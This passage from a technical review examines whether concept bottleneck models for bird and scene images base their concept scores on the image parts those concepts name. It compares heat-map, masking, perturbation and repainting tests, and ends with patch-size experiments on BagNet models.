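Here $p_i$ is the peak and $k_i$ is the keypoint for the $i$-th photograph–concept pair, $N$ is the number of pairs, $L$ is a reference length, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Saralajew and colleagues report PCK@0.15, where $\alpha = 0.15$. Their main text defines $L$ as the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, but the formula in their appendix divides by 224, the width of the input image. They give the resulting distance as about 34 pixels.

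A circle of that radius covers about 7% of the image, less than half the area of the 90-pixel box, so a model will usually get a lower PCK@0.15 than trustworthiness score. PCK also depends heavily on $\alpha$. One of their models, trained on voted labels, had a PCK of 11% at $\alpha = 0.05$, 42% at 0.15 and 95% at 0.50. The 95% is evidence only that the peaks are somewhere near the bird.

Saralajew and colleagues designed that model to compute each concept score from one small patch of the image (patch-local scoring). The heat map's peak is then the patch that produced the score, so they need no separate method to find it. They left out the standard CBM and the CEM, whose features draw on the whole image and give no comparable map.

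### Errors that come from the map

For standard models, a trustworthiness score depends on both the model and the method used to make the heat map. In 2023, Furby and colleagues applied three heat-map methods to the same CBM. For most parts, the average distance from the map's peak to the keypoint was about a third larger with Integrated Gradients than with LRP or the plain gradient.

Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++ for the older models because it gave those models their highest scores. This variant of Grad-CAM keeps only positive gradients, so its cell values no longer add up to the logit. The choice favors the older models, but the highest-scoring method doesn't necessarily describe a model best. The paper's own model gets its maps from its prototypes, so its higher scores partly reflect a different way of making maps.

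The transformers raise the same problem. The post-hoc CBM drops from 46.4% on DenseNet121 to 10.7% on DeiT-S. Either the transformer uses the wrong regions far more often, or Grad-CAM++ is worse at tracing the regions a transformer uses, and the benchmark results don't show which.

Even dividing the score exactly among the grid cells doesn't show which pixels produced it. A cell in a deep layer responds to an area much larger than the patch of image beneath it, and in the ResNets that most CBMs use, this area covers most or all of the image. The cell over the throat can therefore carry information about the crown. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in prototype networks, whose maps also come from a late layer. A standard CBM also averages over the grid before it scores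 any concept, so swapping the contents of two cells would leave every concept score unchanged. Training on concept labels therefore does nothing to keep information about the throat in the cell above it.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) show that a heat map can move to the wrong part of a bird even when the photograph looks unchanged. They started with photographs in which a prototype network correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head. They then changed the pixels to move the match, by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, often with a high similarity score, and still classified every photograph correctly.

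Ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to move a match, so this shows that the link between map and image can break, but not how often it does. The same researchers also tested a more common disturbance, JPEG compression. They trained networks on CUB after strongly compressing the photographs of half the species. When they showed a network the uncompressed version of a test photograph from one of those species, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the two versions look alike to a person. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, and the maps didn't show this.

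Huang, Xue and colleagues tried to measure how well deep layers preserve the layout of the image. They computed the similarity between each pair of cells in a shallow layer, which stays close to the pixels, and in the last layer, then compared the two patterns. An ordinary prototype network scored 12.4% with ResNet34 and 22.8% with ResNet152, where 100% means identical patterns. These figures overstate the problem, because deep layers are supposed to change which cells look similar. For example, white feathers and a white sky have similar features in a shallow layer, but a useful deep layer should separate them.

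A peak over the throat may therefore reflect the crown, and a peak over the belly may reflect the throat. Other evidence can help settle individual cases. When Huang and colleagues removed the bird's head, the grey forehead score barely moved, which is consistent with the Grad-CAM map for that concept being concentrated on the underparts.

### Errors that come from the keypoints and the box

A keypoint marks a single position, but a wing covers a large area. If the map peaks at the wing tip and the keypoint is near the shoulder, the test can record a miss even though the peak is on the wing. For small parts, the test can record false hits. A 90-pixel box spans 40% of the crop in each direction, so on a bird that fills the crop it can contain the beak, eye, crown and throat. A "white throat" map that peaks on the crown then counts as a hit.

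This makes some high scores easier to reach than they look. Saralajew and colleagues sort the CUB part concepts into 17 groups, seven of which are on the head: beak, crown, forehead, eye, nape, throat and head pattern. If the groups were the same size and the box were large enough to hold the whole head, a model whose maps always peaked in the middle of the head, whatever the concept, would score about 41%. That is higher than most models in the benchmark, even though the model wouldn't be distinguishing between parts.

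Both tests also ignore everything except the peak. When a map covers the whole bird, small differences decide which cell is highest, and the throat may contribute almost as much as the belly even if the peak falls on the belly. A miss can therefore occur even when the score is partly grounded in the throat. A hit can also occur when the score draws on the rest of the bird, so even a trustworthiness score of 100% would not establish locality.

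The choice of photographs also limits the tests. The trustworthiness score covers photographs that contain the concept according to the voted labels, including any in which the part is hidden. The earlier prototype test left out photographs in which the part was not visible, but the formula for the newer score doesn't exclude them. If the benchmark counts hidden parts as misses, even a perfectly grounded model can't reach 100%.

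Saralajew and colleagues filter more strictly. They keep a pair only if the concept is present, the worker was at least fairly certain, the keypoint is visible and the model predicts the concept. This left about 68,000 pairs for the model trained on voted labels. They acknowledge that the filter removes every false positive. Neither test covers errors such as a yellow-throated bird that a model scores at 0.9 for "white throat", where a user would have most reason to check where the score came from.

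## Testing by changing the image

A heat map estimates which pixels produced a score. A more direct test is to change some pixels, run the model again and see whether the score changes. Huang and colleagues did this for a single photograph by removing a bird's head. In the June 2025 journal version of their paper, Raman and colleagues turned the idea into three metrics and applied them to whole datasets.

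### Three kinds of change

Each metric is the absolute difference between the score $g_j(x)$ for concept $j$ on image $x$ and the score on a changed image, averaged over the $k$ concepts. The metrics differ in how they change the image.

Locality leakage measures the worst case. It keeps every pixel in the concept's local region $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ fixed and searches for the values of all other pixels that change the score most:

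$$h_l = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big| \quad \text{with } x'_a = x_a \text{ for every pixel } a \in \mathcal{L}_j(x).$$

The search uses projected gradient descent, where each step moves the pixels slightly in the direction that changes the score most, then restores the pixels inside the region. For "white throat", the throat stays unchanged while everything around it may turn into noise. A value of 0 means that nothing outside the throat can affect the score, and a value of 1 means that some pattern outside can push it from one extreme to the other. This metric does not measure leakage of class information into the scores, despite its name.

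Locality intervention uses real images instead of a search. Among the images in the dataset $X$ that have the same label for concept $j$, it picks the one whose score differs most:

$$h_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x' \in X,\ c_j(x') = c_j(x)}\ \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|.$$

Locality intervention tests whether a concept's score stays stable across images that share its label. Two photographs of white-throated birds should both score near 1 for "white throat", whatever else differs between them. Because the throat also differs, the metric reveals little about which part of the image the score comes from. With voted labels on CUB, a predictor that recognises every species and outputs that species' list of labels gives the same score to all photographs with the same label. Its locality intervention is therefore exactly 0, although it never uses the throat. A predictor that does use the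 throat would do worse, because some photographs labelled "white throat" don't show one.

Locality masking covers part of the image. Write $M(x,j)$ for the image after a constant value, such as black, replaces every pixel in the region of concept $j$, and $S_j$ for the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with that region. The metric has two halves:

$$h_{rm} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|g_j(M(x,j)) - g_j(x)\big|, \qquad h_{im} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{j' \in S_j}\big|g_j(M(x,j')) - g_j(x)\big|.$$

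Relevant masking, $h_{rm}$, tests grounding and should be high, while irrelevant masking, $h_{im}$, tests locality and should be low. For the imaginary predictor from the first section that uses both the throat and the crown, hiding the throat lowered the "white throat" score from 0.88 to 0.45, and hiding the crown lowered it to 0.50. If these are the only two parts, its relevant masking is 0.43 and its irrelevant masking is 0.38. The predictor that uses only the throat gets 0.78 and 0.

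### Shapes that carry no clues about each other

A network gains accuracy on bird photographs by looking outside the concept's region. To test what happens when this doesn't help, Raman and colleagues generated images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square, with two concepts per position ("is square" and "is triangle"). The positions vary independently, so the images lack the correlated clues in the paper's theorem.

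Convolutional concept predictors with three to seven layers all ended training with perfect concept accuracy. Locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every combination of depth and dataset, and above 0.9 for the seven-layer networks on every dataset. So for a seven-layer network, some pattern elsewhere in the image can turn a confident "square" into a nearly confident "not square" without any change to the square itself.

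Deeper networks usually have more parameters and a larger receptive field (the area of the image that can affect a neuron). To separate these factors from depth, the researchers held each one fixed in turn, for example by making the shallow networks wider. The seven-layer networks still had a locality leakage of 1.0, and leakage never fell as depth increased from four to seven layers. Adding noise to the images did not change the trend either.

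The trend did not hold for multilayer perceptrons, where every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. With ten neurons per layer, locality leakage was 0.80 for one layer, 0.47 for two and 0.74 for three, with wide variation between runs. The effect of depth therefore seems specific to convolutional networks, or at least to small ones like these.

High locality leakage does not mean that the networks learned a shortcut. The training images contained only triangles and squares, so nothing in training determined how a network should respond to noise in the other positions, and the search looks for the most damaging noise. When Raman and colleagues added a penalty for moving far from the original image, locality leakage fell, but they could still find slightly changed images with leakage near 1.

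The masking test gives a much better impression of the same kind of network. When the researchers covered a concept's own shape, the score of a seven-layer CBM changed by 0.500 on average, and when they covered another shape it changed by only 0.052. (They write in the table's caption that they left out masking for the shapes, but the table lists these values.)

A change of 0.500 sounds like half of the ideal, but it is what a perfectly grounded predictor would get. Suppose a predictor scores 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and gives some fixed score $a$ whenever a mask covers its region. If the concept is present in a share $p$ of images, the average change is

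$$p\,(1-a) + (1-p)\,a.$$

Each position holds a square in about half of the images, so $p = 0.5$ and the result is 0.5 for any $a$. The seven-layer CBM therefore comes close to the ideal under masking but has the worst possible locality leakage. Locality leakage measures whether anything outside the region could ever change the score, which matters if someone may tamper with the image. Masking is more relevant for a user with an ordinary photograph.

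Neither kind of failure shows up on unmodified images. Raman and colleagues computed two existing impurity scores, which measure how much the prediction for one concept can tell you about other concepts. Both scores stayed within a narrow range and indicated low impurity at every depth, while locality leakage varied widely. The impurity scores compare predictions with labels, so a network that is right on every test image gets a low impurity score regardless of how it would respond to other images.

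### Changes to training that did not help, and one that did

Raman and colleagues tried several ways of lowering locality leakage on the shapes:

- Early stopping ends training before a network overfits. Networks trained for 30 or more epochs (passes through the training data) had perfect concept accuracy and a locality leakage of at least 0.9. No shorter run combined perfect accuracy with low locality leakage.
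- $\ell_2$ regularization penalises large weights. The strongest setting brought locality leakage down to about 0.5, but accuracy fell too. Without a loss of accuracy, it stayed at 0.6 or more.
- Adversarial training adds deliberately disturbed images to the training data. Locality leakage remained between 0.6 and 0.9 at every depth, and for shallow networks it was higher than without the treatment.
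- Residual connections give the class prediction a direct path from the image, so that class information need not pass through the concept scores. Networks with five and seven layers still had values near 1.

In an earlier version of the paper, Raman and colleagues also tried training the concept predictor alone before joint training, and reweighting correlated concepts as Heidemann and colleagues had proposed. On the bird images, both methods lowered irrelevant masking but reduced accuracy, and neither raised relevant masking. Removing the smallest weights from a trained network helped only when the network was small.

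These failures are weak evidence about shortcuts on CUB. Most of the experiments used shapes that offer no shortcut, and their aim was to lower the worst case over unlimited changes to the image. A treatment that failed in these experiments might still make a bird model rely less on the crown.

More varied training data did help, as measured by locality intervention. The researchers trained on between 25% and 100% of the available concept combinations. With half of the combinations, locality intervention fell to 0.06 on the shapes with eight positions. It fell to 0.14 on CUB and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which each concept is whether an object such as a bowl is present.

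The result on the shapes is easier to interpret, although dropping combinations also removed the training images that contained them, so some of the gain may come from having more images. On CUB, if the experiment used the voted labels, training on half of the combinations meant training on half of the species. The improvement could then mean that the network had learned to recognise more species, which lowers locality intervention even if the network attends no more closely to parts.

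### Covering parts of birds

In the bird photographs, Raman and colleagues covered a part with a black circle with a radius of 30% of the image width. They left uncovered any pixel closer to the keypoint of another part, so a mask on the throat stops halfway to the breast. For COCO, they covered the object's bounding box. The table gives the average change in concept score.

| Data | Model | Own region covered | Other region covered |
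|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Shapes | Standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |

On CUB, covering the named part changed a score about as much as covering a different part, for all four models. For the standard CBM, the changes were 0.113 and 0.107. Raman and colleagues read the 0.113 as a sign that the predictor hardly needs the part, but a grounded predictor would get about the same value, because present concepts are rare in CUB. With $p = 0.1$, from the 1-to-9 ratio that Koh and colleagues give, the formula above yields 0.10 for a predictor that answers "absent" when it can't see the part,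 and 0.18 for one that falls back on the concept's overall frequency. The problem is the 0.107, which should be close to 0.

The researchers found the same pattern when they filled the masked region with the average colour of the training images instead of black. With either fill, covering the belly affected the belly scores no more than the scores for the back or forehead. They also tested larger masks on the tail, because the rule about neighbouring keypoints can leave some of a part uncovered. They expected tail colour and tail shape scores of at least 75% to drop to around 50% once the tail was covered. Even the largest circle, which covers about 28% of a square image, did not change these scores much.

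### Two readings of the small numbers

Raman and colleagues call CEMs and ProbCBMs a "potential panacea" for problems with locality and recommend using them where possible. They argue that representing each concept with a vector or a distribution captures more than a single number can, which helps the predictor tell concepts apart. On the shapes, these models lowered locality leakage from 1.000 for the standard CBM to 0.724 for the CEM and 0.635 for the ProbCBM. On the birds and in COCO, covering an irrelevant region changed their scores less.

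Saralajew and colleagues interpret the same bird results as insensitivity, meaning that the scores don't respond to the named part either. The masking values favour this interpretation. If a confident predictor depended on its own part, its scores on CUB would change by at least about 0.10 when that part was masked, or somewhat less if the scores were less extreme. The CEM's value of 0.035 is about a third of that, and the ProbCBM's 0.008 is less than a tenth. A low value for irrelevant masking is meaningful only if the value for relevant masking is high.

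The results on the shapes also count against the recommendation. The CEM's score changed by 0.380 when a mask covered the shape being scored and by 0.355 when it covered another one, while the standard CBM distinguished the two cases almost perfectly. The best evidence for the newer models is the ProbCBM's result on COCO, where covering the object itself had three times the effect of covering another object, compared with one and a half times for the standard CBM. But covering the object changed the ProbCBM's score by only 0.024, so its score for "bowl" hardly changed when a mask hid the bowl.

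Saralajew and colleagues tested a CEM on CUB with voted labels. For each positive concept in a photograph, they blurred the matching part and measured how far the concept's score fell. They left out absent concepts, which would dilute the result, so a grounded score could fall by 0.8 or more. They also blurred random places and unrelated parts for comparison.

| What they blurred | Average fall in the CEM's concept score |
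|---|---|
| the named part | 0.034 |
| a random place | 0.017 |
| an unrelated part | 0.031 |

The last two values follow from the reported differences of 0.017 and 0.003. The score fell slightly when the bird lost any part, and by almost the same amount whether or not the concept named that part.

This result has two weak points. First, the CEM's scores are probabilities, and the sigmoid flattens large logits. A fall in the logit from 8 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.982, so a small drop in the score can reflect a large loss of evidence. But the flattening affects all three rows, so it can't explain why blurring the named part has the same effect as blurring an unrelated part. Second, blurring a white throat leaves it white, so some of the evidence for colour concepts survives. The black masks of Raman and colleagues remove the colour too, and the CEM barely responded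 to them either. The same blur also substantially lowers the scores of a patch-local model, so it does remove evidence that a network can use.

Blurring the named part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, although the concept's score hardly moved. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a person who inspects the scores would not find out why the prediction changed. This is plausible because a CEM passes a vector per concept to its label predictor. But they do not report how often the species changed when they blurred a random place or an unrelated part, so it is unclear how much of the 19.4% is due to the named part rather than to blurring in general.

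### Masks as unnatural inputs

A model that has never seen a bird with a black disc over its throat may respond to the disc itself, and then the change in score reflects the mask and not the missing throat. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. They blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels and recorded how the predictions of a ResNet-50 changed. In one example, the network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they removed. Over many images, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze and carton. Predictions also changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first.

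In one test relevant to concept bottlenecks, researchers remove the patches that an explanation ranks as most important and check whether the prediction changes. For the ResNet, removing patches in random order changed the prediction about as fast as following the network's own explanations. The masks themselves affected the prediction more than the differences between rankings that the test was meant to detect.

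The standard CBM's results on CUB, 0.113 and 0.107, could have the same cause. If the network reacts mainly to a black shape, relevant and irrelevant masks will have similar effects even when it normally uses the right part. The average-colour mask does not rule this out, because a flat patch of any colour is unnatural. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, add that a mask's outline can give a network signals whatever the mask's colour. Standard CBMs probably do use the whole bird, given the diffuse heat maps and the correlated labels, but this masking result is weak evidence of that.

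The objection is weaker for the CEM and the ProbCBM. An unnatural mask usually adds score changes unrelated to the missing part, but these two models' scores hardly changed on the birds. A mask could still cancel a real response in some cases. For example, a black disc over a white throat might raise the score for "black throat".

Control masks introduce the same artefacts as the test mask without hiding the named part, so the difference between the two effects measures grounding better than either effect alone. The control must resemble the test mask in everything else. A random mask often lands on the background and hides no part of the bird, which may be why it affected the CEM only half as much as masking an unrelated part did. If Saralajew and colleagues had used only random masks as controls, masking the named part would have seemed to matter twice as much as the control, although its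 effect was about the same as that of masking an unrelated part.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that there is no agreed way to erase information from an image, and it favours blurring or inpainting, which fills the hole with plausible content. Both methods depend on settings that can create new problems. In a grounding test, an inpainting generator given the rest of a white-throated sparrow may restore the white throat.

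Other remedies change the model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, sort them into those that retrain it on masked inputs and those that change its architecture, and add a cheaper one of their own. They measure the bias by how far masking shifts the overall frequencies of the predicted classes:

$$\mathrm{Bias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{Class}(f(x'))\big]\ \Big\|\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\big]\Big).$$

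Here $x$ is a clean image, $x'$ is a randomly masked one, and $\mathrm{Class}(f(x))$ is a vector with a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 when the model predicts each class as often on masked images as on clean ones. In brain scans, for example, masking irrelevant areas pushed predictions towards "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. The correction leaves the model unchanged and fits one linear layer on top of its outputs, so that the prediction for a masked image matches that for the clean one.

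These repairs make sense for ordinary classifiers, but they can defeat a test of grounding. Suppose researchers retrain a CBM on randomly masked birds and keep the voted labels. When a mask hides the throat, as the branch did in the earlier example, training rewards the network for guessing the throat's appearance from the rest of the bird. A linear correction to the concept outputs could have the same effect by raising the "white throat" score whenever the "striped crown" score is high. In either case, the model would respond less to masks because it had become better at guessing.

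Vision transformers allow a cleaner test, because they can run with some patches missing. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches from a transformer instead of blackening them, it mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. Researchers could test a CBM with a transformer backbone the same way, by dropping the patches over the throat and, as a control, an equal number over the belly.

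Covering everything except the bird tests only whether a model predicts concepts from the bird rather than the background. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that masking the background lowered the concept accuracy of a model called LDCBM by 5.45% on CUB, the smallest drop among the models compared. A model can pass this test and still predict throat concepts from the crown.

### Repainting a part

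Researchers can avoid masks by changing what the part looks like. If a blue jay is shown with a yellow crown instead of a blue one, a grounded model should predict a yellow crown. Such birds don't exist, so *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach et al., 2025) generated them with a text-to-image model. Prompting for a blue jay with a yellow crown usually produced an ordinary blue jay. *SUB* therefore generated two images side by side, one of a blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown, forcing them to be similar early in generation and letting them diverge later. After automatic filtering and human checks, the dataset had 38,400 images covering 33 species and 32 substituted attributes.

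Seventeen of these attributes are also among the 112 concepts in most CUB models. The table shows how often each model predicted the new attribute and how often it correctly stopped predicting the old one. The first three rows show hypothetical predictors for comparison.

| Predictor | New attribute reported | Old attribute no longer reported |
|---|---|---|
| examines the part, never errs | 100% | 100% |
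| recites the species' list | 0% | 0% |
| always answers "absent" | 0% | 100% |
| CBM, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| CBM, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| people | 94.0% | 96.8% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time, worse than random guessing, and conclude that the predictions are not grounded in the image. Random guessing is a poor baseline, because a predictor trained mostly on absent concepts leans towards predicting "absent". A more useful baseline would be how often the same models detect these attributes in ordinary photographs that show them. The accuracy reported for CUB doesn't provide this, as it seems to count absent concepts too.

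The second column is stronger evidence of a problem in the standard CBMs. The independently trained model still predicted the old attribute in 48% of the images after it was removed, as it would if it partly reproduced the species' attribute list. It did not rely only on the list, because it also detected the new attribute in 41% of the images. Training on the workers' per-image labels reduced this reliance but did not improve detection. The independently trained model then still predicted the old attribute in 26.4% of images and detected the new one in 32.8%.

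The CEM did best of the models, which seems to conflict with its flat response to blurring. One possible explanation is that a yellow crown gives the network positive evidence, while blurring the crown only removes some evidence, which the rest of the bird can make up for. The CEM in this benchmark also had a concept accuracy of 81.3% on CUB, against 94.9% for the one Saralajew and colleagues tested on blurred images, so it may have learned the species' lists less thoroughly.

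## Why scores draw on the wrong part, and what small patches fix

The heat maps, the masks and the repainted birds all suggest that a part's score often depends on the rest of the bird. Voted labels explain why a network gains from this dependence, but not how evidence from the crown gets into the score for the throat. Saralajew and colleagues name four ways this can happen in a standard CBM: through the area of the image behind each feature, the feature vector that all concepts share, the length of that vector, and the class loss in joint training. Huang and colleagues suspect a fifth, the averaging over the image.

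### From pixels to one vector

A standard CBM averages each channel over the 49 cells of its last feature map, so the weights for "white throat" apply equally to every cell. Suppose one cell lies on the throat and six lie on a white belly. If the network has only learned to detect white feathers, the belly adds six times as much to the "white throat" score as the throat does. A channel that responds only to white throats would avoid the problem, but training doesn't require one when white throats and white bellies usually occur together.

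Huang and colleagues speculate that this averaging causes the low trustworthiness scores. They replaced it with 2,000 prototypes, compared each prototype with every cell, kept the highest similarity, and predicted the concepts from those 2,000 values. Trustworthiness rose by 18 to 28 points on all eight backbones, for example from 22.6 to 44.6 on ResNet18. But some of the gain may come from the new model making heat maps differently. Also, the post-hoc CBM, which still uses averaged features, scored 46.4 on DenseNet121, about the same as the prototype model's 45.9.

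Even without averaging, a single cell already mixes evidence from many places, because its receptive field is large. For a chain of $L$ layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of the receptive field as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at a time. Three layers of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first two layers have stride 2, the width is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. Because strides multiply, the width grows quickly with depth. It reaches 483 pixels for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, found that in most of the backbones used for prototype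 networks, the average receptive field was the entire image.

A cell that can respond to the whole image doesn't respond to all of it equally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that the influence of pixels follows a bell curve and covers only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. The cell above the throat is therefore somewhat shielded from the tail, but much less from the crown or the beak, which may be only a few dozen pixels away.

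### From one vector to 112 scores

A standard CBM computes all 112 scores from the same averaged vector. A feature that helps predict many concepts lowers the training loss more than one that helps predict a single concept. With voted labels, a feature that responds to one species helps predict every concept on that species' list. Saralajew and colleagues expect sharing to make several concepts fire together even when only some of them are present, though they note that this does not directly imply leakage. Their alternative gives each concept its own head, a small set of layers that computes a separate vector for that concept. The separation is only partial because the heads still take the same backbone features as input.

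The length of the shared vector can also affect every score. Leaving aside any constant term, the logit for concept $j$ is

$$\ell_j = w_j^{\top} z = \lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert \cos\theta_j,$$

where $z$ is the shared vector, $w_j$ is the weight vector of the concept and $\theta_j$ is the angle between them. Suppose $w_j$ has length 1 and the cosine is 0.2. If $z$ has length 5, the logit is 1 and the score is 0.73. If $z$ has length 20, the logit is 4 and the score is 0.98, although the direction of $z$, which is what distinguishes one concept from another, hasn't changed. Anything in the photograph that lengthens $z$ makes the model more confident about every concept at once. Length can't change the sign of the logit, so it adds information to soft scores but leaves the yes-or-no answer alone.

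In a standard CBM, Saralajew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.575 between the length of $z$ and the number of saturated concepts. When they fixed that length at 1, the average length of the weight vectors grew from 0.98 to 4.30, which partly compensated for the constraint. When they fixed both lengths, saturation disappeared and concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They conclude that length carries information about the class.

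The collapse is weak evidence for this. The model was already weaker than the CBM in the main part of the same audit, which reached 73%. The ResNet50 models in the patch-size experiment below also use fixed lengths, yet they reach a species accuracy of 65% to 72% from their concept scores. Something else in the weaker model's training may have caused its collapse. For example, cosines lie between −1 and 1, which leaves the label predictor only small differences to learn from.

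### From the class back to the concepts

In joint training, errors on the species also change the concept predictor. For a single photograph, the gradient of the joint loss with respect to one concept score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{c}_j} = \frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \hat{c}_j} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{C_j}}{\partial \hat{c}_j}.$$

In the first section's invented example, the model scored a sparrow's white throat at 0.12. If the white-throated and white-crowned sparrows are the only two species, and training uses cross-entropy losses with the $\lambda = 0.01$ that Koh and colleagues chose for CUB, the concept term of the gradient for that score is −0.01/0.12 ≈ −0.08. The class term is about −4.1, so it pushes the score up roughly fifty times as hard. Any feature that separates the two sparrows can raise the score, including the yellow spot in front of a white-throated sparrow's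 eye.

A test by Margeloiu and colleagues on knee X-rays shows how much extra information a score can carry this way. They trained joint models with only one concept each and measured their error in predicting arthritis severity. The errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Predictors given the concept's true value instead had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, so the joint model's single score must have carried information about severity that the concept itself doesn't contain. Sequential training, where the class loss never reaches the concept predictor, gave errors of 0.56 to 0.76.

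### Shrinking the patch

To measure how much these routes contribute, Saralajew and colleagues varied several of them within one model design. They limited the receptive field by using BagNet. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced this network, a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters. A 1 × 1 filter adds nothing to the width in the formula above, so each feature uses a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on how many larger filters remain. On ImageNet, the correct class was among BagNet's top five guesses 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel patches and about 80.5% with 17-pixel patches.

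The concept model works as follows:

1. The backbone computes features for every position in the photograph, which the researchers cropped around the bird.
2. A head for concept $j$ turns the features at position $(u,v)$ into a vector $z_j(u,v)$.
3. The model compares this vector with a learned concept vector $p_j$ and takes the highest cosine over all positions as the concept score: $s_j(x) = \max_{u,v} \cos\big(z_j(u,v),\, p_j\big)$.
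4. After training on the voted concept labels alone, the researchers freeze the model and fit a linear classifier, called a probe, that predicts the species from the 112 scores.

The probe's accuracy measures how much information about the species the concept scores contain. All figures are percentages.

| Backbone | Heads | Training | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy of the probe |
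|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | one per concept | concepts only | 95.8 | 92.9 | 72.1 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | one per concept | concepts only | 90.4 | 83.2 | 42.8 |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | one per concept | concepts only | 84.0 | 80.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | one per concept | concepts only | 76.2 | 74.0 | 15.9 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | one per concept | joint | 70.6 | 72.4 | 55.0 |
| ResNet50 | shared | concepts only | 82.5 | 84.0 | 64.7 |
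| BagNet, 33 pixels | shared | concepts only | 77.2 | 70.5 | 20.6 |

The receptive field had the largest effect on the probe. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from beyond a local patch. In their results, however, scores from 33-pixel patches account for 43 of the 72 points, or about 60%, so the conclusion holds only for smaller patches.

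Some of the fall has a simpler cause. With voted labels, a correct list of concepts identifies the species, so a model that makes more concept mistakes gives the probe less information about the species, whichever part of the image the model uses. Concept accuracy fell at every step. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to patches too small to show shapes and patterns, or colours that extend over several parts. If Koh and colleagues' ratio of 1 present to 9 absent labels holds here, the 33-pixel model's concept accuracy of 90.4% is no better than always answering "absent". Its AUC of 83.2% shows that it did learn something about the concepts.

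Saralajew and colleagues also point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% reachable from the workers' own answers. This doesn't show that the scores contain the same information as the answers, because the model learned from the voted labels and could reach 43% by recognising some species from a single patch.

Joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, as expected if the class loss reshapes the scores. In the models of Koh and colleagues, which had no limit on patch size, joint training slightly improved concept accuracy. A network that sees the whole bird can satisfy both losses by recognising the species and outputting its list of concepts. With small patches, the two losses seem to compete.

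Sharing one head lowered the probe's accuracy, though one would expect it to rise if sharing let class information in. Saralajew and colleagues blame the cosine scoring. If $k$ concept vectors are at right angles to each other, a shared vector can have a cosine of at most $1/\sqrt{k}$ with all of them at once, which is 0.5 for four concepts. Matching a wing's colour more closely then limits how closely the vector can match its pattern. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, we can learn little from the experiment about sharing in a standard CBM, whose vectors can grow longer to compensate.

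### The head stands in for the wing

Each score comes from one known patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could measure how often that patch was within about 34 pixels of the right keypoint (PCK@0.15). They tested 33-pixel patches in two models, one trained on voted labels and the other on the workers' per-image labels.

| Part that the concept names | Voted labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
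| head | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With voted labels, the model scored body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the bird's head. Limiting the patch size stopped it from combining evidence across the bird, because no patch can contain both the head and the tail, but it could still score a concept from the wrong patch.

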